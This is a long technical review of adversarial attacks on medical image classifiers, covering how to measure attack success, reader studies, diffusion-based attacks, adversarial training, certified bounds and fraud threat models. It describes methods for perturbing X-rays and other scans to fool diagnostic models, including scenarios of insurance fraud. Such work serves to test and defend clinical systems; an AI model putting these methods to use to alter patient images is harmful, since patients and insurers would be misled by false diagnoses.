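$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For an attack success rate p̂ of 0.23, n = 200 images and z = 1.96 (95% confidence), the interval runs from 17.7% to 29.3%. Two models with attack success rates of 23% and 27% on separate samples of this size could easily be equally robust. If both models are tested on the same images, comparing them image by image is better.

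The formula assumes that the images are independent. If the 200 X-rays came from 100 patients, two each, and the results for a patient's two images had a correlation of 0.5, the sample would be equivalent to only about 133 independent images. The interval would then run from 16.7% to 30.8%.

If the attack fails on all 200 images, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate a random sample of 200 would contain no successes about 5% of the time. This limit accounts only for chance in which images were sampled, and a better attack could still succeed on all 200.

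A failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is robust, even if the attack is AutoAttack. For one of the defended photograph models, Croce and Hein measured 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they ran Square Attack with 10 restarts of 10,000 queries each, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Mathematical proofs can rule out adversarial examples within a given distance, but usually only for networks designed to allow such proofs. They also apply only to particular images, so a proof for 200 test X-rays does not cover a new patient's X-ray.

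### Sensitivity, specificity and harm

A pooled success rate treats all errors as equal. Suppose the 46 successes consist of 40 hidden pneumothoraces and 6 false alarms. The attack then succeeds on 40% of diseased images (95% interval 31% to 50%) and on 6% of healthy ones (3% to 12%). If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% before the attack, they become

$$0.90\times(1-0.40)=54\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.80\times(1-0.06)=75\%$$

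These figures assume that the model's original errors remain errors under attack. Clinicians can interpret them more easily than "23%", because a sensitivity of 54% means the model would miss almost half of diseased patients if someone attacked every image.

The tester should repeat this calculation at several budgets and plot accuracy against budget, extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero. The tester can plot the whole curve from the list of Carlini-Wagner distances without running more attacks.

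For models with many findings or grades, clinicians should decide before the test which errors matter most. A report might then count missed emergencies, other missed findings, false alarms, and confusions between findings with the same treatment. A weighted score could combine these counts, but choosing the weights requires judgement, so the report should include the counts as well.

### Image similarity

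Researchers often report SSIM, the structural similarity index, to show that an altered image still looks like the original. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images, and 1 means that they are identical. For one window, with x the original and x′ the altered image, it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

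where μ is the mean pixel value, σ² the variance and σₓₓ′ the covariance. The usual constants on a 0-to-1 scale are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a flat grey area the SSIM falls to 0.69, but in an area whose own pixels vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 it is 0.995. The average for a medical image therefore depends heavily on how much flat background it contains. SSIM also cannot tell whether the diagnosis is still visible, because erasing a small nodule affects only a few windows.

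Some papers also report both the L2 norm and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 norm on a reversed logarithmic scale, so it adds no information. This is why Curl and colleagues found a rank correlation of exactly −1 between the two. One norm, SSIM and a clinician's opinion are more useful than a longer list of similar measures.

### What clinicians notice

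In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether breast radiologists could recognise altered mammograms. They trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. One GAN added cancer-like tissue to healthy mammograms, and the other removed it from mammograms with cancer.

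The diagnostic model, which had an AUC of 0.82, changed its answer on 251 of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly (69.1%). The rate was much higher for images with cancer (42 of 44, or 95.5%) than for those without (209 of 319, or 65.5%).

Five readers then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and labelled each as real, fake or unsure. After studying 100 pairs of real and fake images, they repeated the task with 440 new images. The table gives the percentages they labelled correctly.

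| Reader's experience | Fake, before training | Real, before training | Fake, after training | Real, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29 | 94 | 30 | 85 |
| 13 years | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 years | 35 | 100 | 51 | 97 |
| 7 years | 71 | 94 | 70 | 95 |
| Less than 1 year | 44 | 61 | 27 | 65 |

The readers recognised between 29% and 71% of fakes, but this often-quoted range means little without their results for real images. The least experienced reader recognised 44% of fakes but rejected almost as many real images, which is close to guessing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the other four readers recognise fakes with little or no loss of accuracy on real images, but only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years' experience caught more fakes but accepted fewer than half of the real images.

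The study also provides little evidence about Carlini-Wagner perturbations. The GANs changed the visible signs of cancer and may therefore have changed the correct answer, so the 69.1% is not an attack success rate in the sense used for adversarial examples. The readers judged only whether an image was real, without making a diagnosis, and they saw far more fakes than they would in a hospital.

In a reader study for small perturbations, radiologists would view a mix of unaltered images, images with shuffled noise and attacked images, and could adjust the display window as usual. They would give a diagnosis first and only then say whether anything looked odd. If the diagnosis stays the same and they reject attacked images no more often than shuffled ones, they have not noticed anything specific to the attack. Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch attacks with faint noise because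 the model's output would contradict what they see, but this depends on someone reading the image independently.

### Blur, brightness and generated X-rays

Small-norm attacks leave out many changes that happen without any attacker. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, ask how often a model stays correct when an image changes at random. They define probabilistic robustness as

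$$R(x,\gamma)=P\big(C(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where C is the model's answer, y the correct label, and δ a perturbation of size at most γ drawn from a stated distribution. A worst-case test asks whether any perturbation in that range causes an error.

Probabilistic and worst-case robustness can differ completely for the same model. In the linear example, the gap is 2 logits and its gradient has length 5. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.02 typically shifts the gap by 0.1, so an error is practically impossible. But a Carlini-Wagner perturbation one-eleventh the size is enough to change the model's answer. At the same budget, this model would have almost 100% probabilistic robustness and no worst-case robustness.

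Zhang and colleagues tested two ResNets on small microscope images of colorectal tissue, applying changes such as blur, staining and brightness. The ResNet-18 had 90.7% accuracy on clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 40% for motion blur, 66% for defocus, and 63% and 77% for the two directions of brightness change. The larger ResNet-50 scored about the same on motion blur, at 41%. A small-norm attack would not cover changes of this kind. For example, brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 22.4, five times the norm from brightening every pixel by 0.02.

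They call probabilistic robustness a more practical measure than worst-case robustness. That is reasonable for dirty lenses and patients who move, but not for someone who deliberately searches for a failure. The result also depends on the chosen distribution of image changes. The 40% figure is too pessimistic for a hospital that rarely sees severe motion blur. That hospital could use its own quality-control records to choose more realistic changes.

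*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tests larger changes that still produce a plausible X-ray. Its attack uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The attack adds noise to a compressed version of the X-ray, and the model rebuilds it with the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word whose meaning the attack adjusts. At each attempt, the attack uses the classifier's gradient to change how the text encoder represents the prompt, until the classifier gives the wrong finding for the rebuilt X-ray.

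For atelectasis, the diffusion attack lowered a DenseNet's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39, while PGD and Carlini-Wagner each lowered it to 0.45. Its images were also more similar to the originals, with a mean SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.81 for PGD. Since the PGD baseline was probably weak, these figures do not establish that the diffusion attack is stronger. They do suggest that a classifier can fail on changes other than faint pixel noise. JPEG compression, which might remove such noise, raised the AUC of an attacked multi-disease model only from 0.44 to 0.46.

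A clinician gave the same diagnosis for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images but for only 73.8% of those from the many-disease test. In the remaining 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible disease, so a different answer from the classifier is not necessarily an error. The assessment apparently relied on one clinician, and doctors sometimes change their minds about an unaltered X-ray, so a repeat reading of the originals would show how much disagreement to expect. Testers should also rebuild each X-ray with an ordinary prompt and no attack, because compressing and regenerating an image can remove fine detail. Any fall in AUC on these rebuilt images is the part of the drop caused by image damage.

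## How do the test results guide hardening?

Hardening means changing a model, or the system around it, so that attacks succeed less often or need larger perturbations. The right change depends on why the attacks succeeded or failed. In the table, "backbone" means the pretrained network that a developer builds a product on.

| Test result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| PGD fails, but Carlini-Wagner succeeds at the same budget | Gradient masking, or badly chosen PGD settings | Rerun PGD on the logit gap; disregard the first PGD result |
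| Attacks with full access succeed, but transfer fails | Protection rests on secret weights | Harden the model as if the weights will leak; try closer surrogates |
| Transfer succeeds only from the same pretrained backbone | Target and surrogate retain the same features | Reconsider the backbone, then test with surrogates built on the new one |
| A detector stops only attackers who don't know about it | The attacks never tried to avoid it | Do not count the detector as protection |
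| The attack works at the model's input but not after the full pipeline | The search left out the pipeline steps | Include them and repeat the attack before crediting the pipeline |
| The smallest perturbations cluster in one disease or scanner type | Subtle findings or too few training images | Collect more such images; have a clinician read these cases first |

Developers who skip the check in the first row can mistake gradient masking for robustness. In their medical survey, Dong and colleagues describe a team that applied defensive distillation to brain tumour segmentation on MRI and reported that it worked better against FGSM than adversarial training did. The team tested only FGSM and two of its variants, which distillation can stop by hiding the gradient. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still describes distillation's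 original result as a remarkable improvement, and attributes it to gradients that shrink by a factor of 10³⁰. Gradients that small in a test report would be a reason to attack the logits directly.

A new backbone can make a model less accurate without making it safer. In the transfer experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, training from random weights instead of ImageNet weights made the fundus model harder to attack but somewhat less accurate, and it made the lymph-node model easier to attack. The measured benefit also depends on the surrogate used in the retest. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate lowered the AUC of the randomly initialised fundus model only to 0.63, while attacks built on a surrogate trained from scratch lowered it to 0.44, so a tester who kept the pretrained surrogate would have overestimated the benefit.

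Another option is to start from an adversarially pretrained backbone. Bortsova and colleagues cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues in which this pretraining made models of everyday photographs substantially more robust to white-box attacks, provided that fine-tuning was also adversarial. Bortsova and colleagues regard its effect on transfer attacks as an open question.

### Adversarial training

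Adversarial training changes the model's weights so that the worst perturbation within a budget does as little damage as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels, averaged over the training set (𝔼). Training repeats both steps for each batch, because a perturbation computed for the old weights may no longer be the worst for the new ones.

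Suppose, for example, that a linear model detects a disease from two signs. One is an opacity that makes 100 pixels brighter by 0.3, and each of these pixels has a weight of 0.1. The other is a faint texture that changes 50,000 pixels by 0.005, each with a weight of 0.01.

| Sign | Contribution on a clean image | Most an attack with ε = 0.02 can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 logits | 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2.8 |
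| Texture | 50,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 2.5 logits | 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10 | −7.5 |

Under attack, the texture becomes strong evidence against the disease, so adversarial training pushes the weights on the texture towards zero. This makes the model harder to fool, but it loses 2.5 logits of useful evidence on every clean image. In this linear case, a visual sign of disease is worth keeping only if it changes each pixel by more than the perturbation budget.

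In the soft-tissue CT window used earlier, a perturbation budget of 0.02 corresponds to 8 Hounsfield units. If a lesion differs from the surrounding tissue by less than that, the inner search in adversarial training can erase it, and the model then trains on an image labelled "lesion" that no longer shows one. The training budget should therefore stay below the contrast of the faintest finding the product has to report.

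### Why PGD trains and Carlini-Wagner checks

PGD suits the inner search because it searches for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation limit. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops just past the decision boundary, where the loss is usually far from its maximum. It also takes much longer. According to Mouton and colleagues, ten PGD steps per image multiply the computation needed for training by about ten, so a Carlini-Wagner search of 9,000 steps would multiply it by thousands.

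Carlini-Wagner is more useful as a separate check, since a model can learn to resist the attack it was trained on by masking its gradients. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with PGD, then attacked them with both PGD and Carlini-Wagner at the same L-infinity budgets. For four grades of diabetic retinopathy at 8/255, accuracy was 30.0% under PGD and 27.9% under Carlini-Wagner, a difference of five images out of 240. For three classes of skin lesion, accuracy was 22.4% and 22.7%, respectively. The similar results suggest that these models do not mask the cross-entropy gradient. They are weaker evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack, because both attacks used gradients and the same norm.

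A model whose accuracy drops little under attack may still be a poor classifier, since a model that gave every patient the same answer would have no drop at all. On the two-class version of the retinal task in the same benchmark, an ordinary model had 71.3% accuracy on clean images and 0% under Carlini-Wagner at 8/255. A model trained with MART, a version of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but even its accuracy on clean images was hardly better than random guessing.

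Balli and colleagues used Carlini-Wagner in this way on their CT phantom model. Retraining the model on adversarial images made against its previous version did not make it more robust. They then made new FGSM examples throughout training and gave clean and altered images equal weight in the loss. The Carlini-Wagner success rate on the confidence score fell from 52% to 7%. When they also trained the part of the network that locates the insert, the rate was 13%. Agreement with human observers did not measurably change in detection or localisation.

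The 7% probably overstates the improvement, because the Carlini-Wagner search again missed many adversarial examples. FGSM still changed the score on about 60% of images at a budget near 0.1. Training on single-step examples is also a known cause of gradient masking. A many-step PGD attack on the continuous score would show how much of the gain is real. The preserved accuracy may not carry over to patients either, since finding a plastic cylinder in a uniform phantom is much simpler than most diagnoses.

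In an early experiment on cancer images, researchers trained two-class models on lung nodules in CT, mammograms and brain MRI. PGD lowered accuracy from 75% to as little as 26% on CT, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 94% to 6% on MRI. Adversarial training, with PGD images making up half of each batch, recovered up to 43, 36 and 73 percentage points, respectively. It helped less as the attacks grew larger, and when the perturbations used in training were too large, the models failed to learn even the clean images.

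The researchers also removed the 20% of test images that were easiest to attack. The original model's accuracy on unaltered CT scans then rose by 5.9 points, which implies that it had been right on only about 52% of the removed scans. Its implied accuracy on the removed images was about 62% for mammograms and 73% for MRI. A list of Carlini-Wagner distances could therefore help a developer find cases that the model often gets wrong even without an attack.

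### The diagnostic cost

In a paper published in April 2026, Mouton and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training on five kinds of medical image. They used TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities on the clean and altered images. They weighted the penalty by a factor of 5. The results below are balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for each class), and the attack is AutoAttack at 4/255.

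| Images | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue under a microscope | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal OCT | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| Abdominal CT, organ type | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

Ordinary models fell to almost 0% accuracy under the same attack. On clean images, however, they reached 88.6% for colorectal tissue and 82.9% for retinal OCT, 12.5 and 10.3 points higher than the hardened models. Across all five tasks, hardening lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 12 points.

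Mouton and colleagues tested how much of the ordinary models' advantage came from fragile patterns. They altered each training image until a model assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these images still correctly classified 59% of unaltered colorectal images and 82% of unaltered pneumonia images, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. The fragile patterns therefore contain real information about the diagnosis, which a model loses if it ignores them.

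Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of OCT scans were attacked, the two models would be equally accurate when

$$82.9(1-p)=72.6(1-p)+59.0p$$

This gives p = 0.15, so the hardened model would make more errors overall if fewer than 15% of scans were attacked. Few hospitals would expect that many attacks. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and an attacker can choose the patient and the error. A product that decides payments may therefore justify a larger loss of accuracy on unattacked scans than one that only sorts a reading list.

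Adversarial training can also help when no one is attacking the model. Mouton and colleagues tested models on images with added blur, noise, compression and contrast changes. The hardened model was more accurate than the ordinary one on colorectal images (45.8% versus 24.9%) and on OCT (60.9% versus 27.7%). Only the pneumonia model did not benefit. The changes were artificial, the images were very small, and the ordinary models had not trained on such changes. Ordinary training that includes blurred and noisy images might close much of the gap with less computation.

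Hardening usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes for adversarial training in general and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes for medical images. Papers often report results only for the hardened model, which hides the loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models for everyday photographs with ordinary ones. Compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, the hardened models lost an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset and budget. A hardening report for a clinical product should likewise include the ordinary model's sensitivity and specificity on the same patients.

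Dong and colleagues describe two attempts to reduce the loss. Increasing Margin Adversarial training adjusts the perturbation budget for each image, on the theory that excessively strong perturbations distort the decision boundary. Dual batch normalisation reportedly improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. A developer would need to run a new attack on the product itself before relying on either method.

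### Ensembles, cleaning and randomisation

Developers use ensembles in the hope that a perturbation will not fool every network. Dong and colleagues cite a lung-nodule system that averages adversarially trained networks with different architectures. The main objection is that an attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one network and follow its average gradient. Suppose four networks each have a gap of 2 logits and a gradient of length 5, and the cosine between any two gradients is 0.16. The average gradient has length 3.0, so the smallest perturbation that closes the gap rises from 0.4 to 0.66. Adding more such networks could not raise it above 1.0, so the gain is limited. The lung CT ensemble that Levy and colleagues attacked in this way fell to 0% accuracy.

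Input cleaning doesn't require the developer to retrain the diagnostic model, but it barely helped in a test on chest X-rays. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, a multi-disease model's AUC fell from 0.80 on clean images to 0.51 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gaussian smoothing left it at 0.51, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.52. Stronger cleaning could erase a small lesion, and an adaptive attack can still get past it, as with the blur described earlier.

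Randomisation makes a model's response harder for an attacker to predict. MedRDF, a system in the survey by Dong and colleagues, makes several noisy copies of an image, cleans each one and takes a majority vote among the diagnoses. It works with an existing model and produces a confidence score for the doctor. An attacker can respond by averaging the search over many random copies, as Hosseini and colleagues did against a noise test. Randomness can also give two doctors different answers for the same X-ray. If 60% of noisy copies give "pneumothorax" and the system uses 11 of them, the vote will go against that diagnosis in about a quarter of readings.

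### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer for a particular image. Adversarial training provides no such guarantee, as *CalCErt* (2026) points out. The most common method, randomised smoothing, also adds noise and takes a vote, but it derives a guarantee from the result. If a share p of noisy copies receives the winning diagnosis, the bound in the L2 norm is

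$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A small perturbation hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this as averaging out dangerous but unlikely perturbations.

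The system can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and the system abstains when the vote is too close. Developers report certified accuracy, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines as the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a bound of at least a chosen size. A larger σ can extend the bound but lowers accuracy.

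The clinical objection is that adding so much noise gives only a small bound. On a CT slice in the soft-tissue window, σ = 0.25 means noise with a standard deviation of 100 Hounsfield units, enough to hide many lesions. Yet a bound of 0.58 doesn't even cover a change of one grey level in every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, which has an L2 norm of 0.88. With σ = 0.5, the bound would cover that change if 96% of the copies agreed, but the noise would be twice as strong. The bound also doesn't cover blur, rotation or overall brightness changes that exceed it in L2 norm.

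Medical work on certification is recent. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to models that outline structures. *CalCErt* extends certification from the diagnosis to its calibration, or how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. A perturbation could leave a diagnosis of "pneumothorax" in place but lower its probability from 95% to 55%, and a doctor might then give it less attention.

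### Protection outside the model

Digital signatures can reveal an altered file, however small the perturbation. The scanner computes a short code from the pixel values and signs it with a private key, and the diagnostic software checks the signature before it processes the image. The check fails if even one pixel changes by one level. It also fails after legitimate compression or resizing, so the hospital has to sign the stored version and verify it before any later step. A signature does not protect against someone who alters the image before signing or after verification, or who has the key.

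Access control reduces the number of people who can alter or submit an image. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers. They also note that DICOM predates concern about cybersecurity. Restricting access to such servers also protects patient privacy and does not reduce diagnostic accuracy, but it offers less protection against employees who need access for their work.

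Query limits make it harder to find a perturbation by trial and error. Dong and colleagues compared Square Attack, which queries the target model, with PGD and Carlini-Wagner images made on a surrogate. The table shows the target model's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Attack | Retina, two classes | Skin, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner through a surrogate | 42.1% | 58.0% |
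| PGD through a surrogate | 47.5% | 58.5% |
| Square Attack with queries | 13.3% | 19.3% |

Limiting how many near-identical images can be submitted would obstruct the most effective of these attacks. Hiding the exact score would obstruct it further, although clinicians may want to see it. Such a limit does not stop images made entirely on a surrogate model, and an attacker with an unrestricted copy of the product can ignore it.

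The retinal results also show one of the warning signs from the previous section. Square Attack reduced accuracy further than PGD with full access, which left it at 21.3%. Each PGD step was 1/255, the entire perturbation budget, so a poor step size is a likelier explanation than gradient masking. In that case, the fix is to correct the test rather than change the model.

A clinician who reads the image before seeing the model's answer can catch an error that no software check detects. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* recommends human oversight for this reason, but notes that a wrong output can still change which patients are prioritized. A pneumothorax that the model misses may wait for hours at the bottom of a reading list. If the product removes scans labeled normal from the list, a clinician may never read the image.

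### How much of the design to disclose

Bortsova and colleagues advise companies to withhold a deployed system's architecture and starting weights, the names of any public datasets used to develop it, and details of the patients, scanners and protocols in the training data. They also suggest customising the architecture, starting from random weights and using less public data, but only alongside explicit defences and only if performance doesn't suffer much. They would still have companies publish how they evaluated the system and on what data.

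Their transfer results support part of this advice. Attacks on randomly initialised fundus models did little damage when the surrogate had a different architecture and was trained on a separate, smaller dataset.

One reply is that such secrets rarely last, because employees change jobs and hospitals may run the software on their own machines. A leaked architecture is as hard to replace as leaked weights. An attacker may not even need the right architecture, since attacks transferred between pretrained fundus models still did great damage when the architectures differed. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who knows everything about the system, and Bortsova and colleagues repeat that recommendation.

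The other reply is that openness makes products safer in ways that have nothing to do with attacks. A hospital needs to know which patients and scanners a model was trained on to judge whether it will work locally, and these are among the details that Bortsova and colleagues would withhold. Independent researchers also need access to find failures that the manufacturer missed. (Bortsova and colleagues released their own code and trained models, since their advice concerns only systems meant for use on patients.)

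The disagreement is mostly about the downsides of secrecy. Hospitals lose little if a company withholds the final weights, and an outsider then has to build a surrogate. But clinicians need a description of the training patients, and withholding it may not hinder an attacker much, since similar public images are often good enough. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for weights than for data descriptions, and a company could show the full design to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement. Whatever the company withholds, the test with full access should determine how much hardening the model needs.

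### Retesting after each change

The model needs a new test after any change to its weights, threshold, preprocessing or defence, because any of these can move the decision boundary or hide the gradient. Rerunning the adversarial images saved from the previous round is a quick first check, and the hardening has failed if they still fool the new version. Passing this check shows little, because those images were made for the old weights. The tester has to run the attack again on the new model, as the failed retraining by Balli and colleagues illustrates.

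Robustness tests should include at least one attack that differs from the one used in training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, eleven robust models of everyday photographs were between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The ranking of models also changed. One model was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%).

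Testing with a different norm from the one used in training can expose other weaknesses. Training with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 covers faint changes spread over the whole image, up to an L2 norm of 3.5 at 224 by 224 pixels. A Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with the same L2 norm can change 500 pixels by 0.16 each, which is far more per pixel than the training allowed. For CT or MRI volumes, it would also be useful to add the frequency attack described earlier.

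Hardening against one kind of attack sometimes helps against others. In the chest X-ray study, researchers retrained the multi-disease model with diffusion-made images as 75% of its adversarial training mix. Its AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.54 under the diffusion attack and from 0.51 to 0.60 under Carlini-Wagner. Both remained far below the original model's 0.80 on clean images. The study compared defences only on attacked images, so the effect on ordinary diagnosis is unclear.

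An attack stops being an independent check once developers adjust the model to pass it. If a team uses Carlini-Wagner results to choose between five versions of a product, the winning version's score will tend to look too good. The team can reserve one attack and one set of patients for testing the final version, or ask outside testers to design an attack after the developers have finalised the weights, the threshold and the defence.

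## How realistic is the threat, and what do regulators require?

The threat is most realistic where a payment depends on a model's output and the person who benefits controls the image. It is less realistic where an outsider wants to harm a patient, because there are easier ways to do that. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK expect manufacturers to manage security risks, but none of the provisions described below prescribes a particular attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark.

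### Who would gain from a wrong answer

Finlayson and colleagues based their 2018 argument mainly on money. The US spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate they cite put the cost of medical fraud as high as $272 billion in 2011. One kind of fraud is upcoding, in which a doctor bills for a more serious diagnosis or more expensive procedure than the facts support. Insurers already ask for test results as proof of some diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues expect them to ask for a diagnostic model's confirmation too, which would give a dishonest doctor a reason to fool the model.

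A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. If an insurer's model had to approve each operation from a photograph of the lesion, a doctor like this could add a perturbation to the photograph to get approval. A company testing a cancer drug could alter CT scans so that a model measures smaller tumours. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images so that the model finds no disease and the insurer avoids paying for surgery.

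These attackers handle the images as part of their work, so they don't need to break in and can choose which images to alter. Finlayson and colleagues point out that borderline cases suit them best, because expert reviewers disagree about those cases. Borderline cases also need less change. In the earlier linear example, the attack had to change about 22,850 pixels by one grey level to overcome a lead of 2 logits. If the model gives "malignant" a probability of 45%, "benign" leads by only 0.2 logits, and changing about 2,300 pixels is enough.

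A doctor could instead submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. But retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could check each submission against the patient's earlier images and those of other patients. An adversarially perturbed image would pass this check because it keeps the patient's identifying features.

Outsiders have a harder task. Bortsova and colleagues expect them to get in through a security breach, although the exposed servers mentioned earlier, spread over 67 countries, could be accessed without hacking tools. But the investigation of those servers concerned access to images, and an attacker also has to put the altered file back before the model processes it. In a penetration test reported in *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) showed that tampering is possible by intercepting and altering CT scans on a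 working hospital's network.

Bortsova and colleagues also cite a forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. This is weak evidence of the threat to clinical images because it is a prediction and combines three kinds of attack across all industries.

### What the 2018 experiments add

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether such fraud was technically possible on their three models. Besides PGD, they used adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker computes once and can paste onto any image. As a control, they used an ordinary patch from a real image that the model had confidently assigned to the class the attacker wanted. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

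| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, full access | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD through a surrogate | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, full access | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch through a surrogate | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The surrogate results matter most for fraud, because a doctor would rarely have the insurer's model weights. But these results probably overstate an attacker's success, because each surrogate had the same architecture as its target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data.

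Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could make every eye look diseased by fixing a patch to the camera lens, without altering a file. However, they only pasted patches digitally. A pattern on the lens would be badly out of focus, and anyone who looked at the photographs would probably notice something wrong. The lens attack is therefore much more speculative than altering a file.

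### The case against

The main objection is that someone who can alter an image can often get the same result more simply. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) make this argument about adversarial examples in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. Similarly, an attacker in a hospital could change the written report or edit the anatomy in the scan.

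An attacker who edits the anatomy in an image can deceive the radiologist as well as the model. Bortsova and colleagues considered such edits less likely because convincing ones are hard to make. Mirsky and colleagues' results weaken that argument. They used a neural network to add and remove lung cancers in CT scans, and the edits fooled three radiologists and a diagnostic model. An outsider who wanted to harm a patient whose scan a radiologist reads would have little reason to prefer a perturbation that fools only the model.

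The objection is weaker for insurance fraud. If the insurer runs its own model on the submitted image, changing the doctor's report achieves nothing. Adding a tumour to the image is risky because a biopsy or later scan could contradict it. A perturbation on a borderline lesion leaves an image that looks genuine and a diagnosis the doctor can defend.

A clinician may notice that the model's answer contradicts the image. But in April 2018 the FDA permitted the first product that detects a disease from images without a clinician interpreting them, and an insurer's automatic check might have no human reader either.

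Preprocessing can destroy a perturbation unless the attacker designed it to survive. A doctor who submits files directly avoids the hospital archive, but the insurer still resizes and compresses the images. The doctor could use claims to query the model, learning from each acceptance or rejection, but the insurer would have a record of every claim.

Technical skill may be another barrier. Finlayson and colleagues list the shortage of computing expertise in medicine as a weakness, since hospitals may build models without considering attacks. The same shortage makes it less likely that a dishonest doctor could carry out an attack alone. Free attack software lowers this barrier, but the doctor would still need a suitable surrogate model.

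### Evidence of real attacks

Finlayson and colleagues call their fraud cases hypothetical, and Bortsova and colleagues say such fraud could happen in the future. They base their argument on motives, access and laboratory tests, not on a confirmed attack against a clinical system.

The best-known cyberattacks on hospitals do not involve adversarial examples. The background section of the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) mentions the WannaCry ransomware, flaws in widely used third-party components, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. An adversarial example is harder to notice than ransomware, which makes systems unusable and comes with a demand for money, because the system keeps running and the error looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

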